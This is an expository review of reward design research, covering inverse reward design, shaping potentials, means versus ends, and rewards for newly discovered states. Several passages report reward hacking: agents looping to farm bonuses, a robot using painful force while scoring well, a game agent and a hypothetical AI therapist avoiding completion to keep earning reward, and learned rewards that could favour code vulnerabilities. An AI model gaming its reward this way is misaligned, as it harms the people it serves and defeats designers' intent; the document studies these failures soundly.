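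An engineer designing a reward for a self-driving car tries it on a few traffic scenes, eventually finds one in which the car behaves badly, and revises the reward. A method by He and Dragan looks for revealing scenes in advance. It maintains a probability distribution over possible true rewards and picks the environment expected to most reduce the distribution's entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

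In the lava illustration, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether lava is harmful. A reward designed for another lava-free environment would not reduce this uncertainty, but one designed for an environment with lava would reduce it by about 0.73 bits on average. If Alice penalises lava in that reward, the probability that lava is harmful rises to 0.89. If she again leaves lava out, the probability falls almost to zero. This time the robot is right to treat the omission as evidence, because it knows she was looking at lava when she wrote the reward.

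When a designer writes one reward for several environments, He and Dragan sum the true reward over all of them inside the exponent instead of averaging it. This has the same effect as multiplying β by the number of environments. With five environments, one of which contains lava, omitting lava from the reward would reduce the inferred probability that lava is harmful from 0.5 to about 2 in 100 million. That is reasonable if Alice checked all five environments carefully, but summing makes it much more dangerous to overestimate her attention.

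The designer can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) introduced this option and treats each reward as independent evidence about the same true reward. He and Dragan cite it as evidence that writing separate rewards is easier for the designer.

They tested their method on a simplified driving task, in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward has six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret on new scenes than choosing scenes at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes tended to repeat difficulties that earlier rewards already handled. One scene the method found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

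They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road, and the rewards designed with their method led to the fewest on new scenes. The method also found near-collisions, which broke none of the seven rules but which the experts rated as bad driving. The study was small, and the experts were colleagues working on a simple task, so it is better evidence that the method finds awkward scenes than that it would make a real car safe.

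If a designer adds a new feature partway through, the method recomputes its belief from all her earlier rewards with that feature included. But it can choose only from the development environments it is given, so the robot can show Alice a map with lava only if its simulator contains lava. He and Dragan warn that an agent may still fail after deployment if these environments differ greatly from the real world.

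*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also chooses environments for what they will reveal, but it asks people to compare two paths instead of writing a reward. The method draws several rewards from a probability distribution over possible rewards, finds the best path under each, and looks for the environment and pair of paths that would make the most informative comparison. For a delivery robot, it might turn a stretch of grass into gravel. Tung and colleagues report that it learns more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that users rated it higher. A person who compares a path through lava with a path around it is much less likely to overlook the lava. But the method varies only what the modeller has made adjustable, such as types of ground or the positions of objects on a table.

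### When a program revises the reward

In many recent systems, a language model takes over writing, testing and revising rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under the same conditions. In the best-known method, the model revises whichever candidate reward led to the highest benchmark score.

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a reward because it led to behaviour she wanted, whereas the program here keeps a reward because it led to a high score. An omission from the reward is therefore evidence about what the score measures. It is evidence about what people want only to the extent that the score reflects what they want.

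A designed reward can differ greatly from what the designer wanted. In one simulated task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the task's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In two other tasks, in which a humanoid robot was meant to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the reference reward. Two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. The study was small and the researchers were the judges, but two hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards. This supports the researchers' view that the reference reward was at fault.

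Some of these methods replace the benchmark score with another model's judgement of images from the run, but that model cannot detect force from the images either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers a way to account for this when the judge is a person. It adds a belief function that assigns probabilities to what the agent may have done, given what the person observed. The person's approval then counts as evidence that they accept the behaviour they believe took place. If they think the robot touched the arm lightly, their approval is no evidence that they would accept 3,000 newtons.

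### What the designer believed about the agent

A designer may know exactly which environment the agent will face and still be wrong about how it works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) therefore gives the agent two models, one of the real environment and one of the environment as the designer believes it to be. The designer starts with expectations about which states the agent will visit or avoid, and then writes a reward that would lead to this behaviour if her model were right.

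The agent uses the reward to infer the designer's possible expectations. It first finds all the policies that would be optimal in the designer's model. The designer may want the agent to avoid any state that none of these policies visits, and she may want it to reach any state that all of them visit. The agent then looks for a policy in the real environment that meets all these possible expectations. If it can't find one, it asks the designer about the states that prevent it from doing so.

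One of the test worlds has a moving walkway that the designer, Alice, doesn't know about. No policy in her model uses it, and the agent never takes such an omission as permission. It treats the walkway as possibly forbidden and asks before using it if it has no other way to meet her expectations. It would treat lava the same way if Alice believed that the agent could never reach it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five types of gridworld, with a program answering the questions from a correct list of expectations. The method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and took less than four minutes in the largest grids, which had up to 144 cells. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

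That last comparison is not a fair test of inverse reward design, because the version it used had no posterior. To save computation, that version gave a high reward to every state the designer might want and a penalty to every state she might not want. The results mainly show that asking helps. The guarantee that the method never breaks an expectation also assumes that the agent knows the designer's model of the world exactly and knows how she expects it to plan.

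Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, drop the assumption that the agent knows the designer's model. They consider things people leave out of a request because they think they will happen anyway. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, but doesn't ask for either because she believes every route includes them. The agent knows about the metro, which would take her underneath both.

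Bottlenecks are states that lie on every route to the goal. The agent collects the bottlenecks from a set of models that the user might have, and treats each as something she may want. If one route passes through all of them, the agent takes that route. Otherwise it asks her which ones she wants, starting with those it cannot reach on any route, since it would have to ask about them anyway.

In grids of 16 cells, the method took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7 to 4.8. In grids of 64 cells, it took about 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four types of world. In the fourth, asking about every bottleneck also took 3.2. No real users took part, and each configuration had three runs. The user must also recognise what she wants when the agent asks, which is easier than listing everything in advance.

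Mechergui and Sreedharan go further and argue that there may be no single true reward for an agent to infer. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but she is mistaken about which switch leads there. Any reward that makes the robot press the switch she has in mind sends it to the unsafe state. They conclude that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one reward that is right in both the designer's environment and the real one.

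The example supports a narrower conclusion, because it works only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would be right in both models. The supervisor would expect the robot to press one switch, and the robot would press the other and still reach the state she wanted.

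## Whether a reward should name means as well as ends

The supervisor with two switches ran into trouble because she rewarded pressing a switch, which was only a means to the end she wanted, the safe state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes a warning from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning that an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

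Singh, Sorg and their colleagues found good reasons to ignore that warning. In the Boxes experiment, and with the bird that could plan only a few steps ahead, rewarding something other than eating led to more food. But their agents were limited, and the designer tested each reward on the agent that would use it. The warning is about agents that are good enough at collecting reward to find a way the designer missed.

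### A bonus the agent can collect twice

In the running example at p = 0.6, a bonus of 8 for entering the junction raises the one-step agent's true total from 6 to 9. Now suppose the agent can step back from the junction to the start without penalty and gets the bonus on every entry. Each loop then adds −1 + 8 = 7 to its designed reward but lowers its true reward by 1.

| Entries to the junction before choosing the better site | Designed total | True total |
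|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 9 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 11 | 87 | −1 |

Whether the agent loops depends on how far ahead it plans. At the fork, an agent that looks one step ahead compares 10 for the better site with 0 for stepping back, and goes to the site. An agent that looks two steps ahead also considers stepping back and re-entering, but that is worth only 7. With three steps, it can step back, re-enter and then go to the site, for a total of 17, so it steps back. It makes the same choice each time it returns to the fork, so the bonus that helped the weakest agent prevents every agent that plans three or more steps ahead from ever reaching a site.

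Discounting prevents endless looping only if it is steep. An agent that plans without a depth limit loops forever if the discount factor γ is above about 0.71.

### A small error with a large loss

Marklund and colleagues' example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1 and the terminal goal gives a large reward, M. The agent can move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise stays there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The designer cares about the long-run average reward.

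With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is always to move. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designed reward is correct except that it gives M/20 = 5 at the instrumental goal. Staying there earns 5 per step in designed reward, while a full round averages 105/102 ≈ 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises the designed reward therefore stays, and its average true reward is the lowest any policy can get.

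The agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever the designed reward there exceeds M/(n + 1), where n is the average wait in the common state. With a wait of 100 steps, anything above 0.99 is enough. An error of M/20 does harm only if the wait is longer than 19 steps. With a wait of 15 steps, which Marklund and colleagues use to illustrate the geometry of the problem, the agent would still go on to the terminal goal.

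Their theorem covers a broader error they call conflation, in which the designed reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value function. This mixture gives some reward to states merely because they lead to later reward. With the numbers above, if the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. A weight of just over 2% on the value function is then enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. They prove that the same thing happens for any fixed positive weight, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

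The order matters here, because the theorem fixes the share first and then finds an environment where it is disastrous. It rules out the hope that a slightly wrong reward always leads to slightly wrong behaviour. It gives no indication of how many environments are this fragile, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to later work. They do identify two properties that they expect to make an environment sensitive:

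- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and allow frequent visits, but give a reward well below average.

The running example has both when the agent can step back. The agent can collect the payoff at a site only once, but it can enter the junction any number of times, losing 1 each time.

Outside their three-state world, Marklund and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments and on thought experiments. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders to get a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements stopped at the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent would have stopped receiving the designed reward. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a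 patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because cured patients stop coming, the AI never moves on to longer periods. They admit that a provider would notice and fix this fault, but the next fault of the same kind would need another fix.

### How means enter a learned reward

In a common method of reward learning, a person watches pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A program then finds the reward function that best explains her choices, assuming that she compares the total reward within each clip. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose only reward is in the top right corner of a grid. Under that assumption, a person should be indifferent between any two clips in which the robot fails to reach the corner, but real people are likely to prefer the clip in which it gets closer.

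Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of the clip's last state to the rewards before it. She prefers clip h to clip h′ with probability

σ( Σ r(sₜ) + V(s_T) − Σ r(s′ₜ) − V(s′_T) ),

where each sum covers the states before the last and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step. The rewards at the start cancel, so her choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The program has no term for value, so it fits her choice with a difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the states and there is enough data, the reward it learns is the value function plus a constant.

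In the three-state example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this reward gives the instrumental goal about 97 more than the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns about 97 per step, compared with about 1.9 for a full round. With a reward learned this way, the agent gets stuck for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01, so the result no longer needs an extreme environment.

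It needs very short clips. With longer ones, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value, in proportions that would have to be measured. The model also assumes that the person knows the true value function. If she is wrong about how the world works, her mistaken plans also become part of the learned reward.

One remedy is to change the program's assumption. Van Roy describes a method that includes both the reward and the value function and learns them together from the same choices. Marklund and colleagues think separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in a fragile environment even a little value left in the reward would be enough to cause harm.

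### Bonuses that cancel

A designer who writes the reward by hand can instead use shaping rewards, the kind that cancel out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave their general form. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back down.

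Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Without discounting, the bonuses around a loop add up to zero because the loop ends where it began. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a force such as gravity, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its two ends. With discounting, the bonuses around a single loop can have a nonzero sum, but over an unlimited time the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever path the agent takes.

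The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so it cannot affect Φ(s₀). The other term shrinks to zero as T grows, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the process stops and there is no discounting, the designer has to set the potential to zero in the stopping state. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The differences between policies' expected returns also stay the same, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, his course slides on the 1999 paper.

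This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the guarantee holds in every environment the agent might face, even if the designer doesn't know which one it will be.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the transitions, potential-based bonuses are the only ones she can add with this guarantee. Roughly, if a bonus is not of this form, the agent can collect different total bonuses along two routes from the same state. The designer can then imagine an environment where the agent has to choose between these routes, and a true reward that slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus. The bonus would lead the agent to choose the wrong route.

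Jenner and colleagues extend the converse to designers who know something about the transitions. Such a designer might know that the agent moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, but not where the walls are. The extension requires that whenever two different states could come next, it must be possible that one action leads to the first and another to the second.

Despite the converse, other bonuses can be harmless in particular tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. If the designer knows that p = 0.6 and that the agent can't step back from the fork, a plain bonus of 8 at the junction is harmless, because going there is already the best policy.

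### A potential of 8 at the junction

If the junction has a potential of 8, every other state has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting, then entering the junction adds 8 to the reward and leaving it in any direction subtracts 8.

At p = 0.6, the one-step agent still values "junction" at −1 + 8 = 7 and "direct" at 6, so it goes to the junction. There, the better site is worth 10 − 8 = 2, while the other site and the way back are each worth −8. The agent goes to the better site, and its designed total of 7 + 2 = 9 equals its true total. A loop's designed total of 7 − 8 = −1 also equals its true total. The table gives the true total for agents that replan at every step.

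| Steps the agent plans ahead | True reward only | Bonus of 8 on each entry | Potential of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 or more | 9 | Falls by 1 with every loop | 9 |

The potential works for the one-step agent because of the term γ^T Φ(s_T). An agent that plans d steps ahead adds the true rewards over those steps to γ^d times the potential of the state where its plan ends, so it uses the potential as an estimate of the rewards beyond its horizon. If the potential equals the true value function, one step of planning is enough.

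The true value at the fork is 10, so a potential of 8 is slightly too low. It makes the one-step agent switch to the direct road when p exceeds 0.7 instead of 0.9, and for p between those values the agent loses up to 2 on average. With a potential of 15, the agent would go to the junction even when it was certain of environment 1, and lose 1. Neither error in the potential affects an agent that plans to the end. A bad potential can therefore mislead a limited agent, but the harm disappears as the agent improves, which is when the plain bonus starts to cause harm.

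Designers can often roughly estimate a value function without solving the problem. In one task Klassen describes, a robot crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and its moves go the intended way 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 and negating the result gives a reasonable potential.

A value function that is harmful as a reward can be harmless as a potential. In the three-state example, an agent rewarded with the value function stays at the instrumental goal. If the designer instead uses those values as potentials and adds their differences to the true reward, the best policy earns an average of 0.97 per step, and staying at the instrumental goal earns −1. This combined reward is called the advantage function, which measures how good an action is compared with the best one available. With average reward, it also includes a constant, here 0.97. Marklund and colleagues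 cite work by Knox and others in which a learned reward that matched this function preserved the best policies, but one that only approximated it led to poor results in several tasks. An approximate advantage function is not exactly the sum of the true reward and potential differences, so the errors may not cancel.

### Agents with other limits

If an agent's only flaw is that it plans too few steps ahead, the designer can resolve most of the dispute by naming the means as a potential. Because the potential's terms cancel, a better planner gains nothing by collecting the reward repeatedly.

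It helps less when the agent's model of the world is wrong. For instance, Sorg's bird that cannot see its worms needs a lasting reward for searching. The converse theorem implies that such a reward leads to the wrong policy in some possible environment, though the bird may never encounter that environment.

A potential may also fail to help an agent that learns by trial and error. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested this in Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. They used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in three ways, with ten training runs for each:

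- As a plain bonus, it led the car to travel further early in training. The car then learned to avoid the goal so that it could go on collecting the bonus.
- As a potential, it did no harm but didn't speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost the bonus again whenever it rolled back.
- As a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, it helped the car reach the goal sooner, and the car did not learn to avoid it.

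The third version rewards the agent's progress in learning, which rolling back does not undo. The potential depends on the agent's history, so the 1999 theorem does not cover it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus is still safe in the long run if the potential never decreases and has an upper limit. Eventually the potential can hardly rise any further, so the remaining bonus is too small to favour a bad policy.

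They also extend the 1999 theorem to agents that face a distribution of environments, with potentials that depend on everything the agent has observed. Bonuses based on these potentials don't change the best way to learn and act across the distribution, and no other form of bonus guarantees this. In their test, each environment had two levers, one that gave a reward 10% of the time and one that did so 90% of the time, and the agent had ten pulls. During training, the agent got a bonus for pulling whichever lever had given a reward first. When this bonus was simply added to the reward, the agent learned to stay with that lever even when it was the bad one. Using it as a potential instead helped the agent learn faster and still find the best strategy.

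These tasks are small, and the researchers rewarded a quantity they already had reason to think was useful. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also compares plain and potential-based versions of a bonus, for a humanoid robot learning to walk, but it too covers a single kind of task. Neither study tests the case the two sides disagree about, in which a bonus chosen for a weak agent is given to a stronger one.

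An experiment could do that directly by generating many environments that differ in how often the agent can revisit the means and the end. Researchers would use only weak agents to search for the best lasting bonus, then turn the same quantity into a potential and into a history-based potential. They would then train stronger agents with each of these, and with the true reward alone, in environments not used in the search. Some agents should have limited planning depth, and others should have a faulty model or poor memory.

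If fragile environments are common, an agent given the lasting bonus should at first earn more true reward as its ability grows, then less, until it earns less than an agent given only the true reward. If they are rare, the bonus should stop helping as ability grows but do no harm. The agents with faulty models would test the case for rewarding means. If the lasting bonus works better for them in new environments than both kinds of potential, rewarding means has a benefit that a cancelling bonus cannot provide.

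## What reward a newly discovered state should get

Suppose the agent reaches the fork and finds site C. If rewards arrive as a signal from outside, the agent can learn site C's reward by going there. But if the designer wrote the rewards as a list with one entry per known state, visiting site C won't reveal its reward, so the agent needs a rule for extending the list.

### Translating the old values

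*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not basic objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. An agent's model of what the world contains is its ontology, so de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

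A designer could define the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world itself, and the agent may learn to manipulate the readings. He instead proposes translating the old utilities (here, the rewards for states) into the new model.

His method uses a map φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state s′ is then

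U₁(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U₀(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. The method chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For example, to predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the new state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back.

De Blanc measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q). This is zero if the prediction Q matches the true distribution P, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. The best maps minimise

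Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(O₁ ‖ O₀φ) + D(O₀ ‖ O₁ψ).

Here x runs over the actions, T holds the transition probabilities and O the observation probabilities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D adds up the divergences for all the states. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula do not match.)

He tested this on an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to the right end of a corridor and 0 to every other cell. The agent starts with a four-cell model of the corridor, then learns that the corridor has five cells. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, the new ends matched the old ends, new cell 2 matched old cell 2, new cell 4 matched old cell 3, and the new middle cell was split about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The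 right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other cell gets 0.

The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the same map would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. That would be the wrong cell if the designer had meant two steps from the left end.

### A split state and a new one

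The running example shows how the formula applies to a state that splits. Suppose the old model contains only site A, with utility 10, and site B, with utility 0. The agent's only action is to wait, which leaves it where it is. A light is always on at site A and always off at site B. The agent then discovers that site A is really two places, A1 and A2, where the light is also always on.

If φ matched A2 entirely with site B, it would predict that the light is off there, and the divergence would be infinite. The best φ matches both A1 and A2 with site A, so both get a utility of 10. In the other direction, ψ maps site A to A1 and A2 with probability 1/2 each. The total divergence is 2 · ln 2 ≈ 1.39, because the old model can't predict which of the two places the agent is in.

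This answer is sensible if the designer doesn't care about the difference between A1 and A2, but wrong if A2 is a decoy. The formula uses only how states behave and what the agent sees in them, so it can't account for a difference that matters only to the designer.

Now suppose that site A stays whole and the agent discovers site C, where the light is on half the time. Two pairs of maps tie for the lowest total. One matches site C 79% with site A and 21% with site B, and the other reverses these percentages. The utility of site C is therefore either 7.9 or 2.1, and the formula doesn't determine which. An even split would predict the light better but would make the old model worse at predicting that the agent stays at site C.

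A more basic limit of translation is that each new utility is a weighted average of old ones, so site C cannot get more than 10 or less than 0, even if its true reward is 30 or −1,000. An agent that relies on translation never has a reason to prefer a new state to the best one it already knew. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

### Diamonds after a change of physics

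*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explainer website Arbital, discusses how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The designer could measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but she may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. Even if she does, she may not know how to find them in a model that the agent has learned for itself.

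Suppose the agent considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and then observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. It would behave the same way if it believed in quantum physics but gave every quantum universe the same utility. Leaving a state out of a model can therefore have the same effect as not caring what happens there.

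A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. That claim seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc's method is such a formula, at least for small models.

Rebinding can also require a judgement about values. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. The old definition doesn't settle this. Arbital compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in each other.

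A commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from writing the definition by hand. If an agent learned what a diamond is from examples, it could repeat the same learning process after its model of physics changed. This is a good reply for ordinary diamonds but less convincing for carbon-14, because the examples may never have included a case where the difference mattered.

### Rewarding features or whole histories

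A designer can also attach value to features, such as the amount of gold at a site, instead of to states. If site A has two gold bars and a reward of 10, then a site C with six bars gets a reward of 30. Unlike translation, this rule can give rewards outside the old range. It assumes that every bar is worth the same and that only gold matters.

Defining reward over whole histories of the world lets the designer make an event's value depend on what came before. But a history that passes through the newly discovered site C is also new, so the designer still needs a way to score it, such as by its features.

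Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* combines the two approaches. It treats a person's ontology as a function that gives the strength of each feature in a history. As in inverse reward design, the value of the history is a weighted sum of its features. In this paper, each weight is how much the person likes the feature. Her ratings depend on the strengths she believes are present, which may differ from the true ones.

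In one example, a child rates four stories for which the agent knows the strength of each feature:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. With these weights, the agent can score stories the child has never heard. For example, a story with strengths of 1, 2, 1 and 0 on these features, in the same order, scores −2 + 4 + 1 = 3.

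This fails if the person never notices a feature that matters. In another example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Her ratings are then consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so an agent that learned from them might add vulnerabilities on purpose. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability she notices fixes the problem, even if she still misses the earlier one. In general, her ratings determine a history's value if its true feature strengths are a weighted sum of the strengths she believed she saw in the examples.

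The agent can do without the person's exact features if it has a larger list of its own, provided that some linear map turns its features into hers and its account of her beliefs into her actual beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest taking this list from the internal activity of a large AI model, because earlier research has found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns there. They have not tested this, and they describe the part about simulating a person's beliefs as the most speculative. A larger list also requires more data. With 10,000 features that vary independently, the agent needs at least 10,000 rated examples to be certain of every weight.

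The theory also assumes that every history has a definite strength for each of the person's features. If her concept of carbon doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, the agent has no definite strength to infer.

### How likely the new state is

The agent may hear about site C before it knows whether the site exists. It then needs a probability as well as a reward, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule from assumptions about how people choose. The main assumption is that if two options have the same outcome in every new state, the discovery does not change which of them the agent prefers. It follows that the odds between any two old events E and F stay the same:

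π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes states and shares out their probability in proportion among the rest. This rule adds states and takes probability for them in proportion from the old ones.

Suppose the agent starts by assigning a probability of 0.95 to environment 1 and 0.05 to environment 2. It then learns of a possible environment 3, which is the same as environment 1 but also has site C, with a reward of 30, beyond the junction. If the agent gives environment 3 a probability of 0.1, the probabilities of the other two fall to 0.855 and 0.045, and their odds are still 19 to 1. "Direct" is now worth 9.55 and "junction" is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 29 = 11, so the agent goes to the junction.

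The rule does not supply the 0.1, so the agent has to find it elsewhere. The decision depends on this number because the junction is better only if environment 3 has a probability above about 2.6%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either. That is true, but a Bayesian agent can choose its prior before it starts, while this agent must choose a new probability with every discovery.

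A discovery can also be evidence about the old states. Suppose the agent first hears of site C from a traveller, and such travellers are four times as common in environment 2 as in environment 1. With p = 0.6, the odds in favour of environment 1 should fall from 3:2 to 3:8, but reverse Bayesianism keeps them at 3:2. A defender could say that meeting the traveller is ordinary evidence, which the agent should handle separately. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a more general rule along these lines, in which the agent extends its beliefs to the larger set of states and then updates on any evidence the discovery provides. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the discovery provides no evidence.

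The discovery might even rule out a state the agent had thought possible, and Valenzuela-Stookey generalises Karni and Vierø's result to allow this. Keeping the old odds is therefore a reasonable starting point when the agent learns only that something is possible, but not when the way it found out is informative.

### Giving discoveries a value in advance

An agent that has often been surprised may expect to be surprised again. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to the agent's list of possible outcomes and give it its own utility, u. A low u represents fear of the unknown, and a high u represents excitement about it.

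They give the example of a patient who chooses between an old medication with no unknown side effects and a new one that may have some. Suppose success has a utility of 10 and failure 0. The old medication works 70% of the time, so its expected utility is 7. The new one works 80% of the time, fails 10% of the time and has an unforeseen effect 10% of the time. If that effect has utility u, the new medication's expected utility is 8 + 0.1u, and the patient should take it if u is above −10. At u = −30, its expected utility is only 5. Their earlier model does not include the unforeseen effect, so it would average over only the other 90% of cases and give the new medication an expected utility of 8/0.9, or about 8.9.

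In principle, an observer can measure u from the agent's choices between a known outcome and "whatever turns up". These choices can only cover cases where a discovery takes place, because otherwise there would be no unknown outcome to deliver.

The theory allows a discovery to make the agent expect fewer surprises, as when mapping a new region leaves less of the Earth to explore, or more, as when discovering the structure of DNA raised new questions. The theory assumes that the agent's attitude to gambles over familiar outcomes stays the same. Karni and Vierø cite one experiment that could not reject this assumption and another in which people's attitudes to risk changed. The researchers who ran the first experiment suspect that people in the second still expected surprises, which would affect u instead.

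For a designer, u is like the value of 12 that the optimistic agent gave the unopened door. A designer can use the theory to find u for someone who already has feelings about the unknown, but not to choose u for a robot. The theory also applies only until the discovery. Once the agent knows what site C is, it needs a specific reward for that site, and this reward may be very different from u.

### Four rules for site C

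The agent could give site C a default value, translate the old rewards, infer a reward from the designer's aims, or ask her. The table compares these rules for an agent in environment 1.

| Rule | Reward for site C | What has to be true | Evidence that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default value | A number set in advance, such as 0 | One number suits most surprises | Discovered states turn out to have very different true rewards, or mostly fall on one side of the default |
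| Translation | 2.1 or 7.9 in the example with the lights | States that look and behave alike have similar true rewards | The designer values two similar states differently, or values a new state outside the old range |
| Inference from aims | 30, if gold is worth 5 a bar and there are six bars | The agent can recognise the features she cares about, and her past choices reveal their weights | She disagrees with the predicted rewards for states that the agent has not seen her rate |
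| Asking | Whatever she answers | She understands what site C is and knows what she wants | Her answer changes when she sees more of the site or hears it described differently |

A designer can test the first three rules before she uses the agent. She picks a state whose reward she has already set, removes it from the agent's model, lets the agent discover it, and compares the rule's reward with her own. A rule that fails this test is unlikely to do better on states she didn't foresee. Passing is weaker evidence, because those states are probably stranger than the one she removed.

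Inference seems the best of these three when site C contains familiar things in a new arrangement. Translation suits cases where the model changes but the designer still cares about the same things, such as when the agent gets a more detailed map of the same corridor. A default is a poor estimate of any particular state's reward, but a low one can still be a useful precaution.

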